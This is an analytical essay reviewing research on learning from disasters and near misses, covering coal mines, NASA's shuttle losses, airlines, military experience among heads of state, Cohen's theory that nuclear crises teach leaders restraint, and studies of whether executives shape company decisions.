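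The reason is easier to see if we divide an organisation's history into stretches that each end with a failure. Within each stretch, the number of past successes rises until the failure, so the failure always comes when that number is highest. The calculation therefore makes past successes appear to raise the risk of failure. Because the real failure rate never changes, the calculation has to offset this by making past failures appear to lower the risk.

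Bennett and Snyder list the launch study and the surgeon study among those that used a similar method, though they don't claim to have refuted either. The flaw would bias results in the direction the launch study found, so that result deserves less confidence. The surgeon study found the opposite, that surgeons did worse after their own failures. The flaw is unlikely to have created that finding, though it may have made it look more certain than it is.

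Bennett and Snyder then used a more reliable method on about 111,700 American liver transplants. They tested whether a patient's death within a day of surgery affected the next patient's risk of dying within a day at the same centre. They found no sign that staff learned from the death, since learning should have lowered that risk. It was about 2%, compared with a usual risk of about 1.2%, though with a wide margin of error. The death may not have caused the extra risk, because a centre that is short of staff for a few weeks could lose two patients in a row for the same reason.

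### How fast the lesson fades

Coal mines provide the clearest figures on forgetting. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined whether American mines became safer after a disaster. According to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster*, the data cover 938 fatal accidents at 20,864 mines between 1983 and 2006. A mine that had just had a fatal accident was about 85% less likely to have another over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before.

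A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year. A fatal accident at a different mine reduced it by 2.5% to 3%. So a death at the same mine made about thirty times as much difference as a death elsewhere, the reverse of what we might expect from the results for surgeons. But the mines had about 39 fatal accidents a year in total, and the small effects of accidents elsewhere could add up, particularly if those accidents led to stricter regulation.

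The 85% figure may depend on very few accidents. Madsen estimates that an average mine has a 0.4% chance of a fatal accident each year, or one every 250 years. At that rate, we would expect seven or eight of the 938 accidents to be followed by another at the same mine within two years, even if nobody had learned anything. Large mines have accidents more often, so the expected number is probably higher. A mine that closes or cuts production after a death would also have fewer accidents for a while without anyone becoming more careful.

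Still, the return to the old level of danger is a reason to believe the improvement was real. If the first accident had simply been bad luck, the risk afterwards should have been normal from the start, rather than dropping sharply and then rising again.

Madsen suspects that mines' safety gains after an accident fade because workers leave. About 37% of mine workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to go, 40% of those present at an accident would still be there after two years and only 10% after five. The fading fits this pattern fairly well. But mines were still much safer after two years, when most of the witnesses would have gone, so new equipment or closer inspection probably helped too. If direct experience is what makes people careful, a company can become less careful through ordinary turnover, even if no individual forgets anything.

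Drug companies also seem to cycle between focusing on safety and focusing on new products. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) developed this idea from NASA's two shuttle disasters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia 17 years later, then tested it on drug companies. Of 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Over time they shifted their attention back to new products.

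The researchers blame staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and complacency after a long period without errors. Polidoro says no company in the sample managed to focus equally on safety and its other goals. These figures measure attention more than safety, though. A regulator might demand extra trials after an error, and a company that has lost a profitable drug may have less money for inventing new ones. The cycle could therefore occur without any executive changing their mind about risk.

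### A career without a disaster

Most people who run dangerous technology never have a disaster of their own to learn from. If a plant has a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of working there for 20 years without seeing one is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82%. At an average coal mine, using Madsen's figure of 0.4% a year, the chance of working 20 years without seeing a fatal accident is about 92%. Someone would have to work at the 1% plant for 69 years to have an even chance of seeing a disaster.

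The other 18 people also get a misleading picture. Each has seen at least one disaster in 20 years, which is a rate of 5% or more, at least five times the true rate of 1%. Since the remaining people, about four-fifths of the total, have seen none, nobody's own career shows the true rate.

Experiments by the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read its odds, but to choose as if it were rarer than it is when they have to learn the odds by trying. A 20-year career, like ten button presses without a loss in an experiment, is too little experience to show much about a disaster that comes once a century.

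Even people who have suffered a loss may not stay careful for long. *Failing to learn from experience about catastrophes* (Meyer, 2012) reports two experiments in which people could earn money by learning how much to invest in protection against hurricanes. Participants soon began to forget, and their investments depended heavily on recent events.

One solution is for managers to learn from disasters at other plants as well as their own. An industry with 100 such plants would have about one disaster a year, so a manager could study about 20 over a career. This may be hard in practice, since accidents elsewhere had so little effect on safety in the coal mines.

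### Near misses

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so in principle people could learn from them before anyone dies. Tinsley, a management researcher, argues that many and perhaps most man-made disasters follow near misses. This link can look stronger than it is, because investigators search for earlier warnings after a disaster but not when nothing has gone wrong. But even if most near misses are not followed by disasters, people need to know which ones to take seriously.

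Experiments suggest that people often learn the wrong lesson from near misses. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and NASA employees and contractors rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and worse after a failure. An organisation that promotes managers on such ratings will reward some of them for luck.

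In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures but told only some people about earlier near misses. Those who were told chose the riskier option more often. The researchers think near misses make a risk feel smaller, even to people who know the calculated risk. A later study by the same team, *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found a similar effect in the general public and even in professional risk experts, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

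How people react to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became bolder when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had been avoided, but took more precautions when they saw the same kind of event as a disaster that had almost happened. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

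In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, 2015) told some people about an earlier hurricane that had threatened them but done no damage. These people were less likely to protect themselves against the next hurricane than people who had heard about no earlier storm, or about a near miss with obvious bad effects. General willingness to take risks was the same in every group, but those who had heard about the harmless near miss were more optimistic. The near miss had changed their risk perception, not their risk preference. This is somewhat encouraging, because a belief about danger should be easier to change than a preference for risk.

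These experiments are limited as evidence about direct experience, since the participants mostly read about near misses instead of living through them. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of a real near miss. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina, and Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore the second warning because the first storm missed them, but did not find one.

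### Challenger and Columbia

The best-known account of near misses in a real organisation is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights before 1986, gas damaged the seals, but the shuttle came back safely each time. Engineers and managers studied the damage, decided that the risk was acceptable and carried on flying. People at NASA came to expect damage that the designers had never intended, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

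The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might not work in the cold. Managers went ahead, a booster joint failed, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan argues that the managers had followed NASA's procedures for years and were not knowingly gambling with lives, and that each safe return had made damage to the seals seem more tolerable. If so, choosing more cautious managers might not have changed the decision.

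NASA made a similar mistake with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. Pieces of foam had come off on many flights, and in October 2002 one hit a booster without endangering the crew. Three months later a piece struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up during reentry. People at NASA had gotten used to this hazard even though the whole agency knew about Challenger, which had a different cause, and some of the staff had lived through that disaster.

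### What a near miss is evidence of

It isn't always foolish to find a safe escape reassuring. Suppose a manager thinks that a system is equally likely to be fragile or robust. In a fragile system, a dangerous event turns into a disaster half the time. In a robust one, it does so only 5% of the time. A dangerous event occurs and there is no disaster. A robust system had a 95% chance of escaping and a fragile one had a 50% chance, so the manager works out the chance that the system is fragile like this:

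0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.95) = 34%

That is lower than the 50% the manager started with, so the near miss seems to be good news, but the manager has ignored that a dangerous event happened at all. Suppose these events happen in 20% of years in a fragile system and 2% of years in a robust one, and never more than once a year.

| What happens in a year | Chance in a fragile system | Chance in a robust system | Chance afterwards that the system is fragile |
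|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous event | 80% | 98% | 45% |
| Dangerous event, no disaster | 10% | 1.9% | 84% |
| Disaster | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |

The same near miss now raises the chance that the system is fragile from 50% to 84%. A quiet year is only slightly reassuring, because most years are quiet even in a fragile system.

The error grows with each near miss. A manager who counts only the escapes would put the chance of fragility at about 13% after three near misses. The manager would feel safest when there was most reason to worry, much as people at NASA did with the O-rings.

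The ten-to-one ratio is only an assumption. With these figures, a near miss is evidence of fragility whenever dangerous events are more than 1.9 times as common in fragile systems as in robust ones (0.95 ÷ 0.50). Damaged O-rings easily meet that condition, because gas shouldn't reach the seals in a sound joint. Hurricanes don't, because they are no more likely to strike weak houses than strong ones. The owner of a house that withstood the full force of the wind has some reason for confidence, but if the storm turned away at sea, the owner has learned nothing about the house. We would likewise need to know why a nuclear crisis or an AI incident happened, and what stopped it, before taking any comfort from the fact that it ended without disaster.

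### How airlines use near misses

Commercial airlines have unusually good records of near misses and strong reasons to study them. In *Airline Safety Improvement through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed data on large American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Georgetown McDonough's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, airlines learned from near misses, but only from types that people already knew could cause accidents. They may be missing lessons from other near misses.

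The researchers give the example of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455. In March 2000 its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The plane crashed through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had made that kind of approach before without trouble. A longer runway would probably have prevented the crash, so the earlier landings had a smaller safety margin than they seemed to.

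Even with good records, a near miss can be hard to interpret. One study tracked aircraft on the ground at four American airports for a month. None collided, but two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and 6 times at Minneapolis–St Paul. Madsen and colleagues ask whether this means Atlanta is more dangerous or its staff are better at handling planes that are close together.

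Georgetown McDonough reports that these near collisions were 31% more common at Atlanta than at Minneapolis, but the counts it gives don't support that. For every 100,000 times that two aircraft came near each other, there were about 8 near collisions at Atlanta and 9 at Minneapolis. Memphis had the fewest near collisions of the four airports, 5 in the month, but the highest rate, about 30 per 100,000. With so few events, a couple more or fewer would change that rate a lot.

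## Do political leaders who have known war or a nuclear crisis avoid escalation?

Most heads of state never face a nuclear crisis, and in most years they start no armed disputes. Researchers have studied how experience of war or a nuclear crisis affects leaders in two ways. Some have counted the disputes that thousands of leaders started and compared leaders who had been to war with those who had not. Others have followed a few leaders through a nuclear crisis to see whether they became less willing to escalate, meaning to raise the level of force or threat in a conflict.

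### Soldiers, combat veterans and former rebels

Horowitz and Stam recorded the military backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Leaders count as combat veterans if they went to a combat zone where the enemy could have killed them, even if they never fired a shot. A second group contains everyone else who served in a national military. A third, former rebels, can overlap with either of the other two. It covers 20% to 30% of leaders in most decades and includes leaders as different as Charles de Gaulle and Fidel Castro.

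The main outcome is whether a leader's country started a militarised dispute in a given year, meaning it threatened, displayed or used force against another state. The analysis covers 2,124 leaders up to 2001, with roughly one observation per leader per year. It adjusts for the country's material power, whether it was a severe autocracy, the leader's age and time in office, and whether other states had recently challenged the country.

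| Leader's background | Share of observations with a new dispute, before adjustment | Estimated yearly chance, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No military service | 14.0% | 12% |
| Service with combat | 21.5% | 13% |
| Service without combat | 24.1% | 18% |
| Former rebel | 21.9% | 17% |
| Former rebel who also served without combat | – | 24% |

Combat veterans started disputes more often than leaders who had never served, but the difference almost disappeared after the adjustment. So the study gives no evidence that combat makes leaders more peaceful than those who never served. It suggests that leaders who served without fighting are more aggressive than either group.

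If the annual chance of a new dispute rises from 12% to 18%, a dispute occurs about every five or six years instead of every eight. Horowitz and Stam put the increase at 55% for leaders who served in the military without seeing combat and 58% for former rebels. The 55% figure may be too high, since the coefficient in their main model implies an increase of nearly 40%, to about 17%.

Leaders who had served without combat also started more wars. Among combat veterans, the outcome of their own war seems to matter, since those who had fought on the winning side were more likely to start a war than the others. The combined estimates put their odds of starting one at roughly 1.6 times those of a leader who never served, but the margin of error is wide because wars are rare. They resemble the company directors who took more risks after a bankruptcy that did them little harm, since both had come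 through a danger well. For lesser disputes, however, having won a war made no reliable difference.

### Do countries in danger choose soldiers?

Countries that expect trouble may choose leaders with military experience, which could explain the whole pattern. In one of several tests of this, Horowitz and Stam looked at countries whose leader had died in office of natural causes and been replaced through the normal procedure, as when an American vice-president takes over. Nobody chose the timing of these successions, and voters usually care less about a deputy's background. Successors who had served in the military without seeing combat still started more disputes.

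Horowitz and Stam also looked at countries that had been in no dispute for five years and so had little reason to pick a soldier. Service without combat was again associated with roughly double the odds of a dispute, and combat with almost as large an increase. They suggest in a footnote that in such a peaceful country any leader with a military past makes some disputes more likely. That may be so, but it fits poorly with a theory that combat restrains people. Combat was also associated with more disputes among the successors, although that result was only weakly significant. In both groups, veterans who had won a war started fewer disputes than other combat veterans, the reverse of the result for wars.

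In another test, they predicted which leaders had served in the military from whether the country had conscription when the leader was 18 and whether the leader came to power irregularly or through foreign intervention. Predicted service was still associated with disputes. The method works only if these factors affect disputes solely through military service. That is hard to believe of coups, because someone who seized power by force may be readier to use force abroad for other reasons. The test also groups all military service together, so it can't show the effect of combat.

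This objection applies less to the comparison between soldiers who fought and soldiers who did not, because until recently few soldiers could choose whether to fight. Horowitz and Stam cite a study of the India–Pakistan war of 1948 that found exposure to combat was close to random among those who had joined up.

### Where civilians do not control the military

In severe autocracies, leaders who were combat veterans were about eight percentage points more likely to start a dispute in a given year than leaders who had never served. In military regimes between 1945 and 1999, the difference was about seven points. Horowitz and Stam's examples are Adolf Hitler, Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea, and Sarit Thanarat of Thailand.

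They explain this partly by experience and partly by selection. A professional army teaches its officers to defer to civilians, and civilian politics tends to keep the most aggressive officers out of office. Where leaders usually take power by coup, an officer who succeeds is likely to be a risk-taker who has just learned that force works. The abstract of Horowitz and Stam's published 2014 version omits this exception and includes only the findings on rebels and on service without combat.

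In the same analysis, service without combat raised the yearly chance of a dispute by about 15 percentage points in severe autocracies but by only about one point elsewhere, and the smaller effect could easily be zero. Horowitz and Stam hardly discuss this difference, which qualifies their main finding. They conclude that leaders like George W. Bush, who served without fighting, are more likely to use force than leaders like John F. Kennedy, who fought, although both men led a democracy, where the estimated effect is almost zero. In a second model, limited to the years after 1945, there is a difference of 7.5 points outside military regimes, but that group combines democracies with civilian dictatorships.

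Ellis and colleagues found that a leader's background affects the chance of war much more in autocracies than in democracies. Strong boards seem to restrain executives much as democracies restrain leaders.

### Starting a fight and raising the stakes

Surveys suggest that combat can make people more willing to take risks in general but stricter about when to use military force. Horowitz and Stam describe research by Brunk, Secrest and Tamashiro on retired American officers. Those who had been in combat were less sensitive to risk than those who had not, but they thought force was justified in fewer situations.

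Horowitz and Stam also used a long-running survey of Americans who were in their final year of high school in 1965. By 1982, veterans who had gone to Vietnam were more sceptical of an active American foreign policy than veterans who had served elsewhere. The comparison is useful because both groups had been in the military. But America lost in Vietnam, so these veterans may have learned to distrust that kind of war more than war in general.

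By contrast, *The Political Legacies of Combat* (Grossman, Manekin and Miodownik, 2015) found that Israelis who had served in combat had harder attitudes towards the other side and were less willing to support negotiation and compromise. One possible reason for the difference is that the Israelis still live beside the people they fought, while the Americans went home from a distant war.

Veterans may also be cautious about starting a conflict but not about escalating one. Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi found that the United States started fewer disputes when more of its political elite were veterans, but used more force in the disputes it did start. Horowitz and Stam likewise reanalysed Richard Betts's data on senior officers in the early Cold War and found that the officers were no keener than civilians on sending troops or going to war, but more in favour of escalation once a war had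 begun. The political scientist Todd Sechser argues that ties to the military bias people towards rapid escalation from the outset.

The figures on heads of state mostly count who started a dispute or a war, so a leader who starts few fights but escalates every one of them would look cautious.

### Cohen's theory of nuclear fear

Khrushchev's memories of two wars did not stop him from sending missiles to Cuba. The political scientist Michael Cohen thinks Khrushchev changed only when he believed a nuclear war was about to start. In *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), Cohen argues that leaders of new nuclear powers tend to be aggressive until they have been through such a scare, and more restrained afterwards.

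The argument has three steps. First, leaders judge how well nuclear threats work by the examples that come most easily to mind (the availability heuristic). *Fear and loathing* (Cohen 2018) argues that this leads them to overestimate how effective threats are and to try dangerous ones. Second, an opponent pushes back and a crisis develops. Third, a leader who expects nuclear destruction within hours or days becomes frightened, and from then on avoids anything that might lead to another such crisis.

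In *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, Cohen (2015) argues that aggressive leaders change course because of fear they have experienced directly. He writes that no amount of reading history can produce this effect, and that a healthy respect for nuclear weapons is not enough. He also thinks fear restrains only leaders who believe they have some control over whether war breaks out, since others have no reason to hold back. He warns that a leader who expects to be overthrown whatever he does is the most likely to use nuclear weapons. In *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options?*, Cohen (2017) applied this argument to Kim Jong Un. He predicted dangerous crises that would eventually frighten Kim, who would then moderate his threats if he felt he had some control.

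The psychological evidence comes from experiments in which people took fewer risks after seeing frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks. Cohen thinks the effect must be much larger for a head of state who expects nuclear war. That is plausible, but the experiments measured choices made soon after people saw a picture, so they are weak evidence for a change that is supposed to last for years.

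The argument therefore has to rest mostly on historical cases. As Kang explains in a review of *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, Cohen tests the theory against two rivals. In the first, leaders learn from the history of other nuclear powers, so new nuclear powers should be careful from the start. In the second, leaders make threats to show their resolve and stop once the opponent sends a costly signal of its own resolve. Cohen finds that leaders were not careful at first and kept pressing after their opponents had sent such signals.

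### Khrushchev from Suez to Cuba

In 1956 Khrushchev threatened Britain and France over their attack on Egypt. He was bluffing, because Soviet bombers would have had trouble getting past NATO's air defences. Britain and France withdrew, though probably more because of American pressure than his threat. According to his son Sergei, Khrushchev concluded that "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles had a powerful effect."

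According to Cohen, the Soviet Union could reliably hit the United States with nuclear missiles by 1959. Khrushchev pressed the Western powers over West Berlin in two crises, and Cohen finds no sign that he feared imminent nuclear war in either. He did not moderate his behavior afterward, and went on to send missiles to Cuba.

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba. Soviet ships and submarines were still heading for Havana, and a clash at sea could have turned into a nuclear war. Khrushchev told other Soviet leaders, "We started out and then got afraid." On 30 October, after agreeing to remove the missiles, he told the president of Czechoslovakia that the two sides had been on the verge of war. That December he said he was glad to have been frightened if it had helped prevent a war.

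Khrushchev never tried to put missiles back in Cuba. He also accepted the situation in West Berlin that he had called intolerable, and made concessions in talks on banning nuclear tests. His December statement is poor evidence of what he felt in October because it presented his retreat as wise. His private remarks to colleagues are better evidence.

If Cohen is right, Khrushchev's caution was specific to nuclear standoffs, and he learned it from being in one rather than from the two conventional wars he had experienced.

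An earlier nuclear accident may have helped keep the Cuban missile crisis from becoming a war. According to the historian Martin Sherwin, Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba, persuaded its commander not to fire a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov had previously served on a nuclear-powered submarine where an accident gave several of the crew lethal doses of radiation. Sherwin thinks this experience made him more determined to prevent a nuclear war, but nobody can know what Arkhipov would have done without it.

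### Pakistan from Kargil to the 2002 standoff

Pakistan had nuclear weapons by about 1990 and tested them in May 1998, just after India did. The two governments signed a declaration in February 1999 committing them to avoid conflict. A few months later, Pakistani forces crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, in Kashmir. India killed hundreds of Pakistani troops while taking the ground back. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army, soon took over the country.

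In December 2001 terrorists attacked the Indian parliament, and the Indian and Pakistani armies stayed mobilised for ten months. In May 2002 Pakistani-backed insurgents killed 30 people at a military camp in Jammu, and India's prime minister, Atal Vajpayee, threatened to invade. Musharraf replied with three missile tests and nuclear threats. By the end of the month, according to an account Cohen quotes, Musharraf "hardly slept". On 1 June he warned both sides against miscalculation, and a year later he said he was "two hundred percent" sure there would be no war.

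Cohen finds no such statements from Musharraf after Kargil or after the attack on parliament, so he dates the fear to May 2002. He also counts newspaper articles and finds that Pakistani English-language papers carried about eight times as much coverage in the last week of May as they had after the attack on parliament. The coverage shows how alarmed the country was, but it is only indirect evidence of Musharraf's fear.

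Pakistan's policy then became less risky. Musharraf opened secret talks with Vajpayee's successor, Manmohan Singh, and the two may have come close to a settlement over Kashmir. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, then fell almost to pre-1990 levels by 2012.

American pressure is the obvious alternative explanation for Musharraf's change of policy in 2002. After September 11 the United States pressed him to stop supporting insurgents, and Cohen concedes that the timing makes the two causes hard to separate. He replies that Musharraf gave the Americans little. Pakistan handed no militants to India and released many of those it had arrested. But this reply weakens Cohen's case, because if Musharraf gave so little, his policy changed less in 2002 than the theory suggests.

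### Mao and the shorter cases

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. In March 1969, after Soviet patrols on the disputed island of Zhenbao became more aggressive, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet force there. Mao Zedong began to fear a nuclear reprisal. The authorities dug tunnels across the country and moved the leadership out of Beijing because, as Mao put it, "even one atomic bomb will kill many of us." China later agreed with the Soviet Union on ways to prevent conflict, and Cohen writes that it has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since.

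But Mao's fear was also dangerous. When a Soviet delegation flew in for talks in October 1969, China suspected a surprise attack and put its missile forces on their highest alert. Chinese forces stayed on full alert for six months after the talks. A false alarm during those months could have started a war. Mao also fits the condition about control less well than Khrushchev, who could end his crisis by recalling ships and missiles. Mao could do little about a surprise attack except prepare for it.

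Cohen's book also has shorter chapters or sections on Kennedy, Vajpayee and Richard Nixon. Nixon is a difficult case. In *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, a volume edited by Narang and Sagan (2022), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller write that Nixon several times considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and that the United States alerted its nuclear forces to send a signal in October 1969 and again during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. Any restraint Nixon learned from the first alert did not prevent the second.

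Vajpayee is an even harder case for Cohen. In 1999 he said that nuclear weapons were only for self-defence and left India and Pakistan no alternative to living in harmony. But according to Bell and Miller, Indian officials learned from the Kargil crisis that Pakistan was using its arsenal as a shield, and that India could still fight and win a limited war. In early 2003, less than a year after the standoff, Vajpayee's government issued a doctrine that promised "massive" retaliation for a nuclear attack and allowed for nuclear use in response to chemical or biological weapons. Cohen could answer that a leader's caution should be judged by whether he returns to the brink, not by his government's doctrine.

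### Fear or years of practice?

Michael Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, had already argued that new nuclear states are the riskiest. He studied how long a state had owned nuclear weapons, not what its leader had experienced. As Bell and Miller describe the argument, states learn by trial and error when their arsenals make a difference. They can learn this without a frightening experience. Their opponents also learn what to expect of them.

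The two accounts predict nearly the same thing in Cohen's main cases. The Soviet Union had its great scare about three years after it acquired reliable missiles, and China had its war scare five years after its first test. Pakistan's scare came after twelve years if we count from 1990, which would favour Cohen, since the scare seems to matter more than the passage of time. But if we count from the 1998 tests, as his own case study does, it came after only four years, and both explanations fit.

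The older nuclear powers are a possible counterexample to the idea that states need fear to become more moderate. Cohen writes that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France also became more moderate after early conflicts in Korea, Hungary, Egypt and Algeria, but that it is unclear whether fear contributed. If they changed without it, other states could have done so too.

### Other reasons to back down

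Cohen rejects several other explanations for the change in leaders' behaviour. He argues that stronger defences can't explain it, because Kennedy could not have stopped Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba again or issuing another ultimatum over Berlin. The existence of nuclear weapons can't explain it either, because they existed both before and after the change. He also rejects domestic power struggles as an explanation, because Khrushchev and Mao took their greatest risks at the height of their power.

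He says less about the possibility that the quarrels became less urgent. Bell and Miller point out that American–Soviet crises may have become less frequent after 1962 because the two sides had settled the main disputes behind them. The Berlin Wall, which went up in August 1961, had already stopped the flight of East Germans that made West Berlin so hard for Khrushchev to tolerate. When political agreement broke down, tension rose again, and the 1980s brought what some call a second Cold War. Fear might still have helped to produce the settlement, so both explanations could be true.

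Some of the leaders also had little time to return to taking risks. Khrushchev fell from power two years after the crisis, and Kennedy died after thirteen months. Cohen expects successors to behave the same way, since most will have lived through the same scare. Events in South Asia suggest that this caution does not last. In November 2008, three months after Musharraf resigned, gunmen attacked Mumbai with what Bell and Miller describe as Pakistani backing. In 2019, Narang and Sagan note, India became the first nuclear power to bomb the undisputed territory of another. India had a different prime minister by then, so the bombing is stronger evidence against the idea that nuclear states grow calmer with age than against the idea that frightened leaders do. As in the coal mines, caution may be lost when the people who learned it leave.

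It is also hard to tell when a leader has been afraid. Kang objects that Cohen does not explain how an opponent's actions turn into fear in the leader's mind, and that a few cases can't support a general rule. The theory is also hard to refute, because if a leader goes through a crisis and carries on as before, its defenders can always say that he was not frightened enough or felt that he had no control. A fair test would use private records to establish how frightened he was and whether he felt in control before looking at what he did next.

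### Learning that threats work

A leader might just as easily learn from a nuclear crisis that brinkmanship works. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of a book on nuclear threats, Kyle Beardsley offers a reading of the Cuban missile crisis as a success for Khrushchev. In return for removing his missiles, Khrushchev got American missiles out of Turkey and a promise not to invade Cuba. If he saw it that way, his later restraint is more impressive, because he gave up a method that had worked. But he may equally have stopped because he had got some of what he wanted.

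In the book under review, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann find that nuclear threats rarely make other states give anything up. This suggests that leaders might also stop making threats because the threats fail, rather than out of fear, which is close to Horowitz's idea of trial and error. The evidence for every view is thin, since there have been only 19 open nuclear threats to study.

Bell and Miller think nuclear states often learn the wrong lesson. Pakistan appears to have learned that its arsenal limits how hard India can hit back, which makes small attacks safer. That gave India a reason to drop its restraint. India's arsenal grew from between 25 and 40 weapons in 2000 to about 150 two decades later, and it began keeping some ready for use. Military secrecy makes such lessons hard to correct, because few people outside the armed forces can see the evidence.

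There is some evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union learned from nuclear accidents. They set up a hotline, and the United States fitted locks to its weapons to prevent unauthorised use. Accidents involving American nuclear weapons fell from 19 in the 1950s to 12 in the 1960s and one between 1970 and 1980. These improvements did not depend on who was president, so they could outlast any leader's memory. But they did not prevent every false alarm. In 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into a warning computer, and the national security adviser was minutes from waking President Carter to discuss a nuclear response.

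Even if fear does teach restraint, leaders can learn it only by surviving the crisis, so every case Cohen studies ended without nuclear war. His argument also depends on leaders believing that they have some control, and they may be wrong. In *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of David Holloway's history of nuclear weapons, Shaw (2026) refers to leaders' "wild overestimation of their control over the prospect of nuclear war." If each new nuclear power had to go through one such crisis before its leader became careful, and each crisis had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, then with five new nuclear powers the chance of at least one crisis ending in nuclear war would be 41% (1 minus 0.9 to the fifth power).

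## How much of the pattern is caused by the experience itself?

Most studies of executives infer a person's attitude to risk from what the company did, which makes sense only if executives have a real influence on the company's decisions. Unlike Khrushchev, who could order his missiles home, a chief executive shares decisions about debt with a board, lenders and a finance department.

### Do individual managers make a measurable difference?

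Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, developed a widely used way to measure that influence. They followed about 500 top managers who had worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999, for at least three years at each. For a decision such as how much to borrow, their equation amounts to this:

debt ratio = year effect + company effect + current conditions + manager effect + unexplained remainder

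The company effect is the company's usual level of debt, whoever is in charge. Suppose one company usually has a debt ratio of 30% and another 20%, but the ratios are 36% and 26% when the same manager works at each. If conditions don't explain the difference, the manager effect is six percentage points. The method requires managers who change companies, because it can't separate a manager's effect from the company's if the manager never leaves.

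Bertrand and Schoar could explain about four percentage points more of the variation in companies' decisions, on average, when they accounted for individual managers. The increase was two points for debt and 11 for the number of takeovers. The gap in debt ratio between managers at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 16 points, which is large compared with the average ratio of 34%. A manager whose first company had one extra point of debt typically had about half an extra point at the second. This link almost disappeared when they pretended that each manager had arrived three years early, so the change usually happened when the manager arrived. They still don't claim that managers caused the change, because companies don't hire top executives at random.

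Twenty years later, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated the analysis and mostly got weaker results. They then shuffled the data, randomly assigning managers to companies where they had never worked. These managers can't have influenced anything there, yet the results were generally as strong as those from the real data.

In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) explain how this can happen. Suppose a company's debt ratio drifts up by two points a year, from 20% in the first year to 30% in the sixth. Whoever ran the company for the first three years averages 22%, and the successor averages 28%. Comparing the averages attributes six extra points to the successor, even if neither of them had any influence. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms of American mayors, the mayors still seemed to explain 61% of the variation in employment across cities.

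Berry and Fowler measure leaders' effects only by how much better the real leaders fit the data than shuffled ones do. They found little evidence that chief executives affect company performance, but strong evidence that national leaders affect their economies, especially in autocracies. The test can easily miss a small effect, such as one explaining 5% of the variation. Performance also differs from risk-taking, since two executives could earn similar profits with very different amounts of debt.

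Schoar and colleagues used manager effects in their study of people who started work in a recession. They report that 703 of 1,628 managers had a statistically significant effect on beta, when chance alone should produce about 81. But the figure of 81 assumes a 5% false positive rate, and drift can make that rate much higher. Shuffling the managers would give a better estimate of how many false positives to expect.

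*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) examined chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to company policy. If executives have distinct styles, companies should change more than usual when one dies and another takes over. An earlier version, summarised in *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and studied departures due to death, health problems and some retirements. It found no unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability.

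After other departures, companies did change more than usual, especially when the board probably had many candidates. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that boards anticipate what a new executive will do. They also conclude that managers don't carry a style from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar's result on debt.

The best evidence that chief executives matter comes from their stays in hospital. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) compares the same company under the same chief executive, varying only whether the executive was at work. According to INSEAD, the data cover nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish companies, and a stay of five to seven days reduced profitability by 7% that year. Investment also changed, while stays by other senior executives had no similar effect on performance. But this doesn't show that a chief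 executive's caution affects the company, because a company can suffer without its boss even if a bold boss and a cautious one would have run it the same way.

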